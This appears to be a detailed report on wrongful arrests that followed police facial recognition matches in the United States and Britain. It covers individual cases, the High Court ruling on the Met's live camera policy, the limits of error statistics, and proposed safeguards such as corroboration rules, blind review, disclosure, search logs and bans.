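Most likely, a retrospective search using footage of the theft wrongly returned McMahon's photograph, police put him on a watchlist as the suspect, and the camera in Harlesden correctly recognised him. The Met did not explicitly describe this sequence in its reply. The alternative is that the watchlist held a picture of the real thief and the live camera wrongly matched McMahon to it. That would have been a false alert leading to an arrest, which contradicts the Met's figures.

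If the retrospective search made the error, the usual checks on the street could not have revealed it. Officers would have compared McMahon with his own photograph, and his identity documents would have confirmed that he was the man on the watchlist. They would have had to compare him with the thief in the Ikea footage, or check where he had been in February, to discover the mistake.

Police did record a comparison with the thief. Court documents quoted by Starkey mention "the same glasses, similar facial features, a skinny body structure and similar white shoes". McMahon argued that the thief was thinner and walked differently. Glasses, a slim build and white shoes are common, so they add little to a resemblance that the software may already have selected for.

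The Met's statistics would presumably count McMahon's case as a correct alert followed by an arrest. The Met says that police have charged or cautioned more than 1,400 of the 2,100 or more people arrested through live cameras since the start of 2024. That figure does not show this kind of mistake either, because police can charge an innocent person, as they did McMahon. Big Brother Watch has asked the police to disclose how many innocent people they have put on watchlists.

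### The High Court decision

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, first challenged the policy in force when Met officers stopped Thompson. The Met accepted that parts of it were unclear and replaced it in September 2024. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy, and the High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026.

They argued that the policy broke the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. The Convention allows police to interfere with these rights only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police's rules on live cameras failed this test because officers had too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

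Thompson and Carlo said the Met could still choose almost any busy place in London for its cameras. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85% of the Met's area, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The Met calculated that the parts of hotspots where it could physically place a camera covered 7.6% of London.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports as evidence. They reasoned that the size of the area did not show whether officers' decisions were arbitrary, since a rule's clarity does not depend on the size of the area it covers. They found that the policy's limits on the purpose, watchlist and location of a deployment together constrained officers. An authorising officer must also refuse any deployment whose effect on people's rights is out of proportion to its benefits.

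The judges did not decide whether the benefits of live facial recognition outweigh its drawbacks or whether the Met follows its policy in practice. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, and their lawyer only "faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. The Met's records suggested that it had reused watchlists at different locations, but the judges said they could not rule on this because of how the case had been prepared. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

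Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". The judgment does not support so broad a claim, because nobody challenged the accuracy evidence in court and the judges approved a policy that had replaced the one in force when officers stopped Thompson.

They also declined to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras, such as those the Met had installed in Croydon, south London. In a six-month trial there, the cameras scanned about 470,000 faces and police made 173 arrests. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that police recorded one false alert and no wrongful arrests. The Met plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition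 use* (2026). Operators monitor these cameras remotely while officers wait nearby.

Thompson and Carlo said after the ruling that they intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch, in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, asks for public donations to fund it.

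## What the known cases have in common, and how many may be unknown

Neither country publishes an official count of innocent people arrested after a facial recognition match. The known cases come from lawsuits, journalists and campaigners. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU list 14 Americans. The table below adds Alain Vizcay Osorio, Jalil Richardson (whom Argueta and colleagues name) and three people in Britain. It leaves out Shaun Thompson, whom police stopped but did not arrest.

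| Person | Police and year of arrest | Other evidence | What counted against the match | Time held | What freed or cleared them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | – | DNA and fingerprint results that police did not wait for† | 10 days | – | – |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Lineup | Tattooed arms | – | – | – |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | Lineup | Looked different in person; was outside Detroit† | 30 hours | Bond | Charge dropped; $300,000 settlement |
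| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties, 2021 | Detectives' own comparison† | Lived in Oklahoma; online posts placed her there† | About 6 months | – | Charges dropped |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis area, 2021 | Lineup | Victim first rejected his photograph | 16 months | Judge barred the lineup evidence | Charges dropped; suing |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police, 2022 | Probation officer's identification | Alibi† | – | Probation officer withdrew the identification† | Prosecutor criticised the arrest |
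| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 2022 | Detective's own comparison | Was in Georgia; looked different | 6 days | Lawyer pointed out the differences | Warrants withdrawn; $200,000 settlement |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Lineup | Eight months pregnant | Less than a day | Bond | Case dismissed; lost her lawsuit |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada, 2023 | None | Identity documents in a different name | – | – | Casino settled; suing police |
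| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | Lineup | Lived 300 miles away; plate readers had not recorded his cars† | Overnight | – | Charges dropped; suing |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky, 2024 | None† | Was not at the bank | – | Showed he was not at the bank | Charges dropped; suing |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | Lineup | 8 inches taller and 70 pounds heavier; phone was 12 miles away | More than 2 days | – | Case dismissed |
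| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | Detective's own comparison† | Lived in Tennessee; looked different† | 163 days | Bank records | Charges dropped but could return; suing |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando, 2025 | Lineup | – | – | – | – |
| Jalil Richardson | –, reported 2026 | Lineup | – | – | – | – |
| Unnamed man | South Wales, – | None known | Looked different† | About 13 hours | Solicitor saw the suspect's picture† | Apology and damages |
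| Colin McMahon | London, 2025 | Officers' own comparison | Alibi; thief looked thinner† | 24 hours† | Trial | Acquitted |
| Alvi Choudhury | Thames Valley, 2026 | Officers' own comparison | Lived 100 miles away; work meetings; looked different† | Almost 10 hours | Interview† | Apology; claiming damages |

A dagger marks details that come from the arrested person, their lawyers or campaigners and that no court has tested. A dash marks a missing detail. The best-established facts come from sworn testimony, court findings or, in Gatlin's case, body camera footage. McMahon's inclusion in the table rests on an inference, because the Metropolitan Police has not explicitly said how he came to be on a watchlist.

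### The pattern

In 14 of the 19 cases, the main support for the match was another judgement based on appearance. Eight of these were lineups, five were officers' own comparisons and one was the probation officer's identification of Sawyer. In at least four of the lineup cases (Robert Williams, Gatlin, Woodruff and Dillon), police had no other substantial evidence. In Trevis Williams's case, they also cited his delivery work for Amazon.

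Sixteen people had at least one fact in their favour. Nine had an alibi or some record placing them elsewhere, and at least nine looked noticeably different from the offender. Trevis Williams, Lipps and McMahon differed in build, and Choudhury differed in age. Five lived in another state or at least about 100 miles from the crime.

Police could not have known all of this beforehand. The officer who sought Woodruff's warrant apparently did not know she was pregnant. But in at least eight cases police already had some of the contrary information, such as a distant home address or the victim's description of a much smaller man.

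These counts probably make false matches look easier to disprove than they are. Someone who lived 1,000 miles from the crime can show that police made a mistake, but someone who looks like the offender, lives two streets away and was home alone that evening may never be able to, and would then be missing from the table.

At least eight of the 14 people on the ACLU's list are black, a far higher share than in the US population. Some of the others, including Kimberlee Williams, are white. In Britain, the South Wales man is black and Choudhury is British Asian. The American figure is consistent with the higher false match rates that laboratories have found for black faces, but it could also reflect whom police search for and whose photographs they hold. Researchers cannot separate these causes using 19 cases that came to light by chance.

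### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake documents, including a US Army identity card, to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee.

The image used for the facial recognition search was apparently the photograph on a fake card, not a still of the woman in the bank. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) attributes this to Lipps's lawsuit, and Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said the same. If the thief had put someone else's photograph on the card, even a correct match would have led police to the wrong woman. Lipps says the woman on camera had a different build, features and tattoos from hers.

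Zibolski told reporters that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance pictures, Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Fargo police later sent those pictures to the state's intelligence centre, which suggested other people.

West Fargo police did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone. WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports Lipps's claim that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, nevertheless sought a warrant without checking travel records or financial transactions. Her lawyer says an officer looked at her social media and decided she was a good enough match. Zibolski said investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but it is unclear what these were. A prosecutor accepted the case, and on 30 June the state charged Lipps with eight felonies,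 the most serious carrying up to ten years in prison. A judge signed a nationwide warrant the next day.

A US Marshals task force arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting a neighbour's children, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (Carmenaty, 2026). News reports give her time in jail as "more than five months", "nearly six months" or "six months". The dates in her lawsuit, as Carmenaty reports them, give 163 days. She says 108 of these were in Tennessee, which leaves 55 in North Dakota.

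The false match may not explain all 163 days. Lipps's own complaint says Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo police say they could not determine whether the alleged violations or a challenge to her extradition to North Dakota caused the delay.

Even so, Fargo police could have used those months to check the match. Six detectives received an email about the arrest on the day it happened, according to NewsTalk 98.7. Lipps first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October, but police said the assigned detective did not know she was in the state until 5 December, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

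Lipps's court-appointed lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors told the detective about the records on 12 December, and she left jail 12 days later, on Christmas Eve. The purchases or withdrawals they showed were at least six months old by then, so the records could presumably have cleared her before anyone sought a warrant.

Lipps says the jail released her with four cents and no winter coat, in temperatures near 10°F (−12°C). Adam Martin, the head of a local nonprofit, found clothes, a phone and a hotel room for her, then drove her to Chicago to meet her boyfriend, according to KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations*. She says she had lost her home and her car.

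Prosecutors could still bring the charges again. In March 2026 Zibolski admitted errors but declined to clear Lipps, saying "we still don't know who's involved and who's not involved". Lipps is suing Fargo and Heck for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

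### Kimberlee Williams

Kimberlee Williams was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base in Lawton, Oklahoma, on 23 June 2021 when a routine identity check found warrants for her arrest from Maryland, a state she had never visited. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone had impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars.

A bank investigator emailed the thief's picture to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list, not the police investigating the thefts, ran a facial recognition search and sent back Williams's name and photograph. Yu and Wessler report that the investigator told Montgomery County police about the software, but not who had used it or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the thief as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery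 County case.

Two of the counties thus received the result of the same anonymous search as what looked like a recognition by a person, backed by another police force's suspicion. According to the ACLU, the detectives added only their own comparison of the pictures. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although social media posts tagged with her location would have shown that she was in Oklahoma. They also did not investigate a name on a fraudulent cheque that had no connection to the bank accounts.

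According to the ACLU of Maryland, Williams spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail and then more than three months in Montgomery County before Prince George's County held her too. She also lost her job because of the arrest. When the last charges ended in mid-December, the jail released her far from home without money or a phone, and she had to borrow a stranger's to call her family.

### Hours or months

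The table gives a length of detention for 12 people. Six were released within about 30 hours, while Lipps, Kimberlee Williams and Gatlin each spent more than five months in jail. The strength of each person's evidence of innocence does not explain the difference, because Lipps's bank records were better proof than most of the others had.

How soon someone with the power to act looked at that evidence mattered more. In Choudhury's case and the South Wales case, a legal limit on holding a suspect without charge gave police a reason to interview the men quickly. Reid got out in six days because his lawyer persuaded the sheriff's office to cancel its warrants before Georgia sent him to Louisiana.

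Lipps and Kimberlee Williams had to wait in custody for transfer to another state. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978) that courts in the state holding a prisoner may not re-examine whether there was probable cause for the charge. They mainly check the paperwork and whether the prisoner is the person named in it. That check cannot expose a false match, because the warrant names the person who was wrongly matched. A prisoner can argue that she was not in the other state at the time of the crime, but she needs very strong proof and may stay in jail during the challenge. If she gives up the challenge, officers take her far from the family, employer and records that could support her alibi.

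Money also affects how long people spend in jail. Robert Williams and Woodruff went home on bond, but Lipps could not pay $100,000. Other legal trouble can lengthen the stay, as Lipps's alleged probation violations and Gatlin's broken ankle monitor did.

### Guilty pleas and arrest records

Long detention gives innocent people a reason to plead guilty. A defendant who faces eight felonies and cannot afford bail may plead guilty to a lesser charge to go home that week. Nobody in the table is known to have done this, but the table is a poor guide to how often it happens, because a guilty plea usually ends the investigation and a person with a conviction will find it hard to convince a lawyer or journalist that the match was false.

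A wrongful arrest can keep causing harm after prosecutors drop the case. In many American states it stays on record unless the person applies to seal or erase it, and employers may see it. Kimberlee Williams worries about coming to the attention of police again.

In Britain, one mistaken arrest can lead directly to another, as it did for Choudhury. Each wrongful arrest can add a new and clearer picture of an innocent person to the images that later searches may return.

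### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

British police ran 291,341 searches of the national database in the year to March 2026. Two of the arrests in the table, McMahon's and Choudhury's, happened in that year. It would be tempting to conclude that police arrest an innocent person once in about 146,000 searches. But most searches do not lead to an arrest, so this ratio would look reassuring even if many of the arrests were wrong. The useful figure would be:

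wrongful arrest rate = innocent people arrested after a match ÷ everyone arrested after a match

Nobody has published either number for Britain's retrospective searches. If all searches of the national database produced leads at Police Scotland's 2023–24 rate of about 1.5%, they would have produced roughly 4,400 leads in the year. If one lead in 100 ended in the arrest of an innocent person, there would be about 44 such arrests a year. If one in 10,000 did, there would be about one every two years. The two known arrests are consistent with both rates, so they could be nearly all of the cases or a small fraction of them.

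Errors and total scans are better documented for live cameras, but the errors counted are false alerts, not wrongful arrests. British forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Wilding. The forces' false alert figures leave out cases like McMahon's, in which the mistake probably came from an earlier search.

The United States has no national count of facial recognition searches. The closest substitute is The Washington Post's 2025 finding that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records had made arrests without independent evidence. Guariglia (2025) concludes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that officers "routinely" ignore their own protocols.

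The Post counted departments, not arrests, so one such arrest would be enough to put a department among the 15. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty. The 23 departments may also be unusual, since most American forces were not among them. But the practice was clearly not confined to one or two badly run departments, and departments that keep poorer records may do worse.

### How cases stay hidden

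A person can usually discover a false match only if someone discloses the search. Choudhury learned of the search in his case a week after his arrest, because he had filed a complaint. Someone who was released and did not complain might never find out. Reid's warrant mentioned only "a credible source". British campaigners say police do not log all their retrospective searches.

Police may sometimes not know that facial recognition contributed to an arrest. Two of the three Maryland counties apparently did not know that the name they received came from software, so even a complete log of their own searches would not have included Kimberlee Williams. Her case reached the ACLU's list about five years after her arrest, so the list for 2025 and 2026 is probably still incomplete. In Britain, Wilding found two solicitors working on other claims of wrongful arrest.

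Secrecy can also lead people to blame facial recognition when police did not use it. A woman named Crutchfield sued Detroit police, alleging that a face search had led to her arrest. An assistant chief told Michigan Public that officers had never run her picture and had found her through a licence plate seen at the crime scene. Her case is not in the table because her allegation remains disputed. A search log that outsiders could inspect would help settle such disputes and protect police from false accusations.

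### The case for the police

A count of mistakes leaves out the offenders police would not otherwise have found. British forces report arrests of people wanted for assault, kidnap and sexual offences. Wilding reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, considers facial recognition the most important advance in finding offenders since DNA matching. When a victim doesn't know their attacker and police have only CCTV footage, a facial recognition search may be the only realistic way to identify the attacker.

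The available evidence does not show how large this benefit is. Wilding's analysis of published arrests and freedom of information data suggests that police catch suspects this way most often for theft. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9% more than one using the technology, which would make a facial recognition arrest about 35% cheaper. But the calculation included only officers' hours, not the cost of the technology or the seriousness of the offences.

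The Metropolitan Police also reported a 12% fall in some crimes in the part of Croydon with permanent cameras. Wilding found that crime had risen in one area right beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Some offenders may have moved to these areas, though figures from one district are not enough to establish this either.

Police also arrest innocent people without using facial recognition. *Grand Forks police, prosecutors deny wrongdoing in Colorado man's wrongful arrest lawsuit* (Carmenaty, 2026) describes a North Dakota investigation into sexual messages sent to a minor. Officers asked Google about email addresses that turned out to contain a spelling discrepancy, and Google's records led them to Deryck Middleton in Colorado. An officer then searched social media and thought the name of Middleton's dog strengthened the link. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.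 The defendants in Middleton's lawsuit admit the discrepancy but deny that it was deliberate or reckless.

The dog's name misled officers much as a lineup does after a false match. They already had a suspect, and they mistook a coincidence for confirmation. A ban on facial recognition would not have prevented this mistake, and detectives without the software would still rely on tips and witnesses' memories, which also lead them to innocent people.

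A fair comparison would measure both how often each kind of lead results in a wrongful arrest and how many more arrests facial recognition makes possible. Suppose police made 1,000 arrests from other leads, and 3% were of innocent people. If they replaced those leads with facial recognition searches and made 2,000 arrests with an error rate of 2%, the error rate would be lower, but the number of innocent people arrested would rise from 30 to 40.

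## Rules meant to stop a match becoming an arrest

Most rules on police facial recognition aim to prevent wrongful arrests while still letting police arrest offenders. Some restrict which pictures police may search with, and others govern how reviewers check the results. The most common rule is that officers must treat a match only as a lead when deciding whether to arrest someone.

### "Only a lead"

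In an answer to Parliament published by Parallel Parliament, the British government describes a match as "only ever one piece of intelligence, as part of a wider police investigation". In November 2026 HMICFRS reported on how police forces and the National Crime Agency handle retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches. Bot Mutiny quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

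"Some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority, but the finding shows that more than a decade after the national face search went live, the rule had not reached everyone who was supposed to follow it.

One reason may be that forces train the wrong people, or too few of them. The official guide *Police use of facial recognition* says that police send the picture to someone trained to use the technology. The investigator who receives the result and decides what to do with it is usually someone else, who may have had no training in it.

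Officers can make a wrongful arrest even after being warned that a match is only a lead. The report that named Robert Williams carried a warning that it was not probable cause to arrest, and Jacksonville Beach's policy described matches as "strictly investigative leads". Police in both places still got a warrant after a lineup. Lead-only rules forbid an arrest on the match alone but usually don't define what else police need, so a detective can satisfy them with very little further evidence. In Alvi Choudhury's case, Thames Valley Police cited its officers' own visual comparison of the pictures.

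Pete Fussey of the University of Southampton, who used to advise police on facial recognition, said after the inspection that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems. If so, investigators who accepted the software's match without question were already required to scrutinise it. Repeating that requirement in another policy will change little unless someone checks whether officers follow it.

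### The data protection audits

The ICO has begun to audit police use of facial recognition, but it examines how forces handle personal data, not whether they arrested the right person. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of two forces, Essex and Leicestershire. Essex Police had already paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO audited retrospective searches in Leicestershire, which was not using live cameras.

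A wider ICO report followed in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* quotes its conclusion that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". Forces complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO wanted urgent improvement in senior oversight, staff training, record keeping and checks for accuracy and bias. It also told forces to get images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources and not to keep them too long.

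Compliance is weaker for retrospective searches, which seem to pose the greater danger to innocent people because most of the known wrongful arrests began with one. This may be because these searches are less visible. Police run them at a desk, and the person in the returned photograph may never hear of it, whereas live deployments happen in public. Forces using live facial recognition must also follow a statutory camera code, national guidance and their own published policies, according to another government answer on Parallel Parliament.

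### Requiring other evidence

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams goes further than a lead-only policy. Police there may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or put that person in a lineup without independent and reliable evidence connecting them to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit its cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

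The lineup rule matters most because a witness may well pick an innocent look-alike, as the Notre Dame experiment showed. The rule would have barred the lineup in Williams's own case, since the match was the only evidence police had against him.

Detroit's 2019 rule limiting facial recognition searches to certain crimes did not protect Porcha Woodruff, because it allowed searches for violent crimes, including the carjacking she was accused of. Such limits reduce the number of searches but do not make any particular match more reliable.

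All three known wrongful arrests in Detroit happened before the settlement. This is mildly encouraging, but such cases can take years to become public. The public could learn more from the audit of old warrants if the city publishes how many lacked independent evidence.

Unlike a settlement, which binds one department for a few years, a statute can bind every police force in a state. Indiana's 2026 law bars police from putting someone in a lineup based on a facial recognition match alone, but it is too new to have measurable effects. A bill in New Jersey concerns the next step, the warrant. In Maryland, where police wrongly arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022, the law has since 2024 required police to have independently obtained evidence in addition to a match to establish probable cause.

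All these rules depend on what counts as other evidence. Suppose police learn that a suspect lives within 20 miles of the crime. In an invented example, 80% of offenders live that close, but only 5% of the innocent people whom a national search returns do. By Bayes' rule, the address multiplies the odds of guilt by 16:

0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16

A suspect's chance of being the offender would rise from 45% to about 93%. If the suspect lives further away, the chance falls to about 15%.

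If police searched a city gallery in which 80% of the innocent people also live within 20 miles, the fact that the suspect lives that close would multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. Worthless evidence could therefore qualify under a statute that only listed acceptable kinds of evidence. The strength of evidence depends on how much less likely it would be if the suspect were innocent. Another person's opinion that the faces look alike is weak evidence by that standard.

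Corroboration rules also tend to require only evidence that supports the match. In New York, police cited Trevis Williams's delivery work at Amazon, which fitted the victim's account, although he was eight inches taller than the man she had described. An officer could satisfy a simple corroboration rule with evidence like this, despite the difference in height.

A stronger rule would require police to look for evidence that the match is wrong before an arrest, unless delay would be dangerous, and to record what they found. For Choudhury, that could have meant a call to his employer. In England and Wales this would change the law, since officers with reasonable grounds don't have to make further inquiries. But a guilty suspect who hears that police are asking questions may destroy evidence or run away, so officers would sometimes have to check travel or work records without contacting the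 suspect.

### Changing how reviewers work

Other proposals try to stop the false match earlier, before a detective has a name. Experiments support some of them better than others.

| Change | What experiments found | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Passport officers, nearly all with a short course, matched faces no better than the public; specialist examiners did better | Whether training makes police reviewers defer less to software |
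| A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer | People accepted 25% of false matches labelled "same person" and 19% with no label | Blind review of real police searches |
| Minimum image quality | Untrained people judged 66% of pairs correctly at 30 pixels between the eyes and 51% at 10 | Where to set the minimum for real CCTV stills |
| Hiding similarity scores | Scores had no clear effect on whom people chose | Whether the same is true of trained reviewers |

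Hiding the scores is easy but seems the least useful of these changes. Jennifer Coulson, the examiner in the Williams case, testified that she ignored the scores.

A minimum image quality requirement has better support, and it would have stopped the Williams search. The software probably needs to reject poor pictures automatically, since Coulson rated the picture "poor" and still searched with it. Police would lose some correct matches, and they could estimate how many from old searches.

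Gallery images also need to meet a minimum quality standard. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner warns that poor pictures on Police Scotland's criminal history system could cause the national search to miss people whose custody images police already hold.

Many agencies already have a second reviewer but get little from it. In Michigan, Coulson's reviewer saw a single pair of pictures that a colleague had already judged alike. A blind reviewer would instead get the probe and the whole candidate list, with no sign of which face the first reviewer chose or whether they chose anyone.

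How much blind review helps depends on why the first reviewer made the mistake. If both reviewers more or less guessed among ten plausible faces, they would pick the same one only one time in ten, so blind review would catch about nine in ten such errors. But if one innocent person looks very like the offender, both reviewers will probably choose that face. Blind review should therefore work well against choices like the man ranked 32nd in South Wales and less well against a close look-alike from a huge gallery.

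The European Union's AI Act has a version of this rule, which requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification by this kind of system before anyone acts on it. However, the Act allows EU or national law to exempt policing from this requirement as disproportionate. Separate confirmation is also weaker than blind confirmation, because the second person might know the first one's answer.

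### Telling judges and defendants

If police had to disclose facial recognition searches, they could not attribute a match only to "a credible source", as they did in Randal Quran Reid's case. But merely mentioning facial recognition is not enough to prevent a wrongful arrest, as the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case suggests.

A useful disclosure would give the judge what a sceptical expert would ask for:

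- the probe image beside the photograph it matched, with the date of each
- the number of candidates and the rank of the one chosen
- any other searches with the same picture, including those that found nobody
- what police know that counts against the match

In the Williams case, this would have shown the magistrate weaknesses in the search that came out only in the later lawsuit. An examiner could perhaps attach it in a few minutes, because the system already holds most of it.

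The federal judge in the Osorio case thought a full explanation might have stopped the warrant. But disclosure helps only if judges act on it, and nobody has tested how they respond to information about candidate lists or image quality. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving magistrates two versions of the same warrant application.

Defendants need details of a facial recognition search so that they can look for mistakes that police had no motive to find. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man charged with robbery was entitled to details of the search that led police to him, including the software's error rates. Maryland's law also requires the prosecution to tell the defence about a search.

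This protection comes late, since Reid, Woodruff and Choudhury were already in custody before a lawyer could examine anything. It still shortens a detention, as in South Wales, where the solicitor needed only to see the suspect's picture. Police could show that picture to every arrested person's lawyer before the first interview, unless there is a specific reason not to, and this may be the cheapest reform in this area.

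### Logs and damages

Disclosure and audits depend on records. CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings, but Bot Mutiny attributes the complaint about them to Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch. The ICO also told forces to improve their records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it.

A log of searches also has to record, for each match, whether police questioned or arrested the person, what other evidence they had at the time and whether they later ruled the person out. Whenever police pass on the person's name, they also have to include a note that the match came from software. That did not happen in Kimberlee Williams's case.

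With such a log, an auditor could check a random sample of arrests. If a share p of arrests had no independent evidence, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one arrest in 50 broke the rule. A sample of 30 arrests would include at least one breach only 45% of the time, while a sample of 150 would do so 95% of the time. A small audit that finds no breaches is weak evidence that officers follow the rule. Even a large audit can be misleading if officers don't log every search, and they may leave out the ones they least want an auditor to see.

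Damages are supposed to give police a reason to follow the rules without an auditor, but payments like Robert Williams's $300,000 may be too rare to change how a department works. To use an invented rate, if one arrest in 1,000 led to a payment of that size, the average cost would be $300 per arrest. If following the rules took a detective a few hours per arrest, it could cost more than the lawsuits it prevented.

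To win compensation, a wrongly arrested person has to find out about the facial recognition search, find a lawyer and, in the United States, often overcome qualified immunity. The city or police force usually pays, not the officer. Williams's lawsuit probably did more good through the rules it forced Detroit to adopt than through the payment.

### Bans and moratoriums

Some campaigners think better rules are the wrong starting point. In its submission to the British government's consultation, Privacy International (2026) argues that governments should first ask whether to use these technologies at all or whether something less intrusive would do. It wants governments to ban those that "pose too grave a harm".

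Liberty, a British human rights group, proposes banning live cameras by default, with exceptions only for a serious need and with independent authorisation. It cites the EU's AI Act as a model and wants the law to also cover retrospective searches and officers' phone checks. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against that model, calling the Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to get round. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, would prohibit most uses and asks the government to at least halt the rollout. The government has instead spent £11 million on tripling the number of live facial recognition vans.

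Banning only live cameras would do little to prevent wrongful arrests. Of the 19 known cases, only Colin McMahon's involved a police live camera, and the original mistake in his case was probably a retrospective match. The stronger arguments for a ban concern privacy and protest, and would apply even if the software never made an error.

A ban on retrospective searches would prevent nearly all wrongful arrests like those described here, if it also covered matches supplied by outsiders, such as the casino in Jason Killinger's case. But police would miss offenders they could not find any other way.

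Police can get around a ban on facial recognition by asking another agency to run the search. San Francisco prohibited its police from using the technology in 2019, and Austin, Texas, had a similar restriction, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them. A rule against using results from elsewhere would prohibit this, but enforcing it would again require records.

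Gikay, a Brunel University academic who also responded to the consultation, opposes bans and moratoriums (Gikay, 2026). He argues that live and retrospective searches have proved effective at catching suspects, and that stopping them would prevent regulators from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules.

Gikay's argument would be more persuasive if police had been gathering that evidence. They have searched the national database for more than ten years, yet nobody can say how many of the resulting arrests were of innocent people. Using the technology produces this evidence only if police record the outcomes, and a moratorium wouldn't produce it either. The argument better supports allowing forces to keep searching only if they log what happens after each search, a condition neither side of the debate has much reason to reject.

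### The British government's plans

Britain has no single law on police facial recognition. The inspectors said in November that legislation "hasn't kept up", which makes it harder for forces to understand the legal basis for retrospective searches and the safeguards the public needs. The High Court had approved the Metropolitan Police's policy on live cameras in April, but that judgment did not cover retrospective searches.

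The government opened a consultation in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the government received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion. It also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The Home Office published the government's reply, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November 2026, about a week before the inspection report.

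It promises a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use the technology. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office said in its announcement the same day that this body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A legal code of practice would set rules for all forces, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

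For retrospective searches, the most concrete promise is the new algorithm, which forces can adopt from 2027. The bias tests, the code and the watchdog should also apply to them. The one specific legal limit in the announcement is that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. This fits live cameras much better than retrospective searches, because a detective with a CCTV image is trying to identify someone, not locate wanted people.

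A rule requiring a minimum amount of independent evidence before an arrest could have helped Choudhury. The announcement does not include one, though the code of practice could. The announcement quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects "a real police officer" to make the final decision. Officers made the final decision in every known wrongful arrest, so a legal duty to involve a person would add little unless it also specified what that person must check.

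The watchdog's main power, seeking an injunction, could stop a force that ignored the rules altogether. It is poorly suited to a force whose detectives skip the checks in one case out of 50, and a court would probably hesitate to take away a tool that finds violent offenders. Smaller powers, such as ordering a force to retrain its investigators or reopen a set of arrests, might help innocent people more.

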